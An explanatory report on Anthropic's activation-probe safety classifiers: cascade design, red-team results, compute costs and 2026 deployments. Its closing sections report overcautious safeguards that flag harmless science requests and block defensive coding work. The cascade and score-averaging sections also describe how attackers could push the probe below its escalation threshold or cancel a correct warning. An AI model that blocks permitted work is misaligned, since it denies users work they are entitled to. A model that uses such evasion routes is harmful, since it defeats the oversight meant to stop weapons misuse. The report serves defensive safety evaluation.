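Training barely penalizes the probe for treating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but heavily penalizes even one high score in a harmless exchange, which is appropriate when a single flag can stop an answer. Each of the two changes lowered the attack success rate, and combining them worked best. Using fewer layers made the probe worse.

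### The probe and two text classifiers on 7,000 exchanges

The researchers compared this probe, trained on Claude Sonnet 4, with the two text classifiers from the cascade. They tested all three on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these testers had contributed to the classifiers' training data. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat.

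About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, even though false positive rates on WildChat were equal. An attack also counted as stopped if the detector flagged the exchange at any point, which may overstate the protection if part of a harmful answer had already appeared.

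The researchers then averaged the scores of different pairs of detectors. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. They also outperformed the pair of text classifiers, which cost more to run. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues take as evidence that the probe uses different signals.

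That Spearman correlation cannot serve as ρ in the formula for joint misses, because it measures how similarly two detectors rank all the exchanges, including the many that both catch easily. Two detectors could rank those in different orders and still miss the same few attacks. The lower attack success rate of the combined detector is better evidence that the two detectors miss different attacks.

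Two possible flaws in the experiment probably matter little. First, the researchers chose the mixing weight for each pair on the same exchanges they used to test it, which favours the combinations. But equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. Second, they trained the probe on labels from another text classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4. That should make the probe more like a text classifier, so it would not explain the lower correlation. The probe also performed about as well when trained on the original labels.

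The choice of attacks is a more serious problem. Cunningham and colleagues do not say which defence the testers faced when they produced the 7,000 exchanges. The red-teaming they describe before this experiment was all against text classifiers. If the exchanges came from that work, testers would have adjusted many of the attacks to fool text classifiers and none to fool a probe. The test would then overstate how well the probe works, and how much it adds to the pair, against an attacker who knew about both defences.

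The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of activations. The probe used Sonnet 4's activations, while the two text classifiers were built from smaller models. A text classifier built from Sonnet 4, or from another developer's model, might also have made different mistakes from the Haiku classifier. Without that comparison, the result supports combining detectors that differ from each other, and using a probe as one of them takes very little compute.

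### A probe that decides what the text classifier sees

In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the final score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

With a threshold of 2, for example, a probe score of 1.8 and a classifier score of 2.4 give 2.07, so the system blocks an exchange that the probe alone would have allowed. Scores of 3 and −2 give 0.75, so the system allows an exchange that the probe alone would have blocked. Averaging can prevent a false alarm this way, but an attacker who lowers one detector's score far enough can also cancel a correct warning from the other.

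The cascade creates a further weakness, because the text classifier never sees an exchange that the probe does not escalate. If the probe fails to escalate a share e of attacks, and the combined score misses a share s of the rest, then

total miss rate = e + (1 − e)s

With e = 2% and s = 5%, the system misses 6.9% of attacks, and improving the text classifier can't bring that rate below 2%. An attack like Wen and colleagues' could therefore succeed without fooling the text classifier if it pushed the probe's score low enough.

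Anthropic reduces this risk by setting a low threshold for escalation. The researchers ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, or roughly 110 escalated exchanges for each one the system would have refused.

### Four systems under human attack

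Cunningham and colleagues had human testers attack all four systems. They mainly measured the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Relative computation | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
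| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe with text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe had the lowest rate. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and the one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to develop. None of their attacks got detailed enough answers to all eight questions.

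These numbers are too small to show that adding the probe made the system safer. At the text cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The system with the probe also refused about 40% more traffic than the text cascade, and a stricter threshold alone could lower the vulnerability rate.

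The tests also differed in other ways. The four systems protected three different Claude models, and the later classifiers came from a newer version of Haiku. Before testing the text cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, increased the maximum reward and gave testers sample questions with grading criteria. The bounty programme also missed attacks on the text cascade that worked across all the questions. Experts outside the programme found them, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

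The results suggest that a probe can replace the text classifier that checks all traffic, at about an eighth of the cost, without an obvious loss of protection against skilled attackers who can keep trying. This applies to a system that monitors both prompts and answers, and the same probe and classifier might do much worse as input filters.

### Computation, retraining and access

For each token, a linear probe that reads L layers with d numbers each needs about

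2 × L × d operations

or some 377,000 for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The compute a cascade uses therefore depends almost entirely on how often it runs the text classifier. With a probe as the first stage and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the cascade uses about 0.055 units, compared with 0.43 for the two text classifiers, which accounts for the eightfold saving. An earlier version of Anthropic's system added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the oldest system in the table added about as much, the one with the probe adds less than 1%.

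Switching to a new protected model is harder with a probe than with a text classifier. A text classifier can usually stay in place, although the operator should check its thresholds. A probe depends on the activations of one particular model, so an operator could not simply reuse Sonnet 4's probe on Sonnet 4.5. Training a new probe takes few resources. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their exchange data, and more did not help. They could also train several versions at once on the same activations. Choosing new thresholds and having people attack the new system probably takes more work than training the probe.

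A probe also requires access to the model's activations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have that access for their own models, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model. A company that builds on another firm's closed model normally receives only text, so it can add a text classifier but must rely on the provider for a probe.

Running two detectors also requires maintaining more software. During development and testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers were sound.

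### Probes in commercial services in 2026

All three developers now use detectors that read activations. Google uses probes in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests, although Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI added activation classifiers to its cybersecurity safeguards with GPT-5.6 and built on them for the later model Astra. These classifiers work alongside the model's own refusals, other classifiers and later review of suspicious activity. OpenAI gives no separate results for the activation classifiers, so their contribution is unknown.

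Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a two-stage system. In Fable 5.1, the version open to everyone, a probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account. Screening for a broad topic probably makes the first stage harder to evade than screening for harm, because an attacker has to hide the subject of the request as well as its purpose. However, it also sends more harmless traffic to the classifier, which takes more compute to run than the probe.

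Outside testers found few ways past these safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did produce one by combining help from a second, weaker model with material Fable 5.1 had provided in response to requests Anthropic's policy allows. A better detector would not have prevented this, because each request was acceptable by itself. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. These tests measured the whole system, including the model's refusals, so they do not show how much protection came from the probe.

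Anthropic describes its classifiers as part of a larger set of safeguards that includes access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company credits cybersecurity and biology safeguards with allowing it to offer the latest version of Claude Fable, 5.2, to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos instead.

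The current safeguards may interrupt users more often than the 0.05% in the Sonnet 4.5 trial suggests. Anthropic set them conservatively when it released Fable 5 and reported only that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and the safeguards covered different topics. A flagged request usually went to a less capable Claude model instead of being refused. In Anthropic's tests, an August update reduced these switches on biology questions by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5 did, but still more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with a narrower safety margin.
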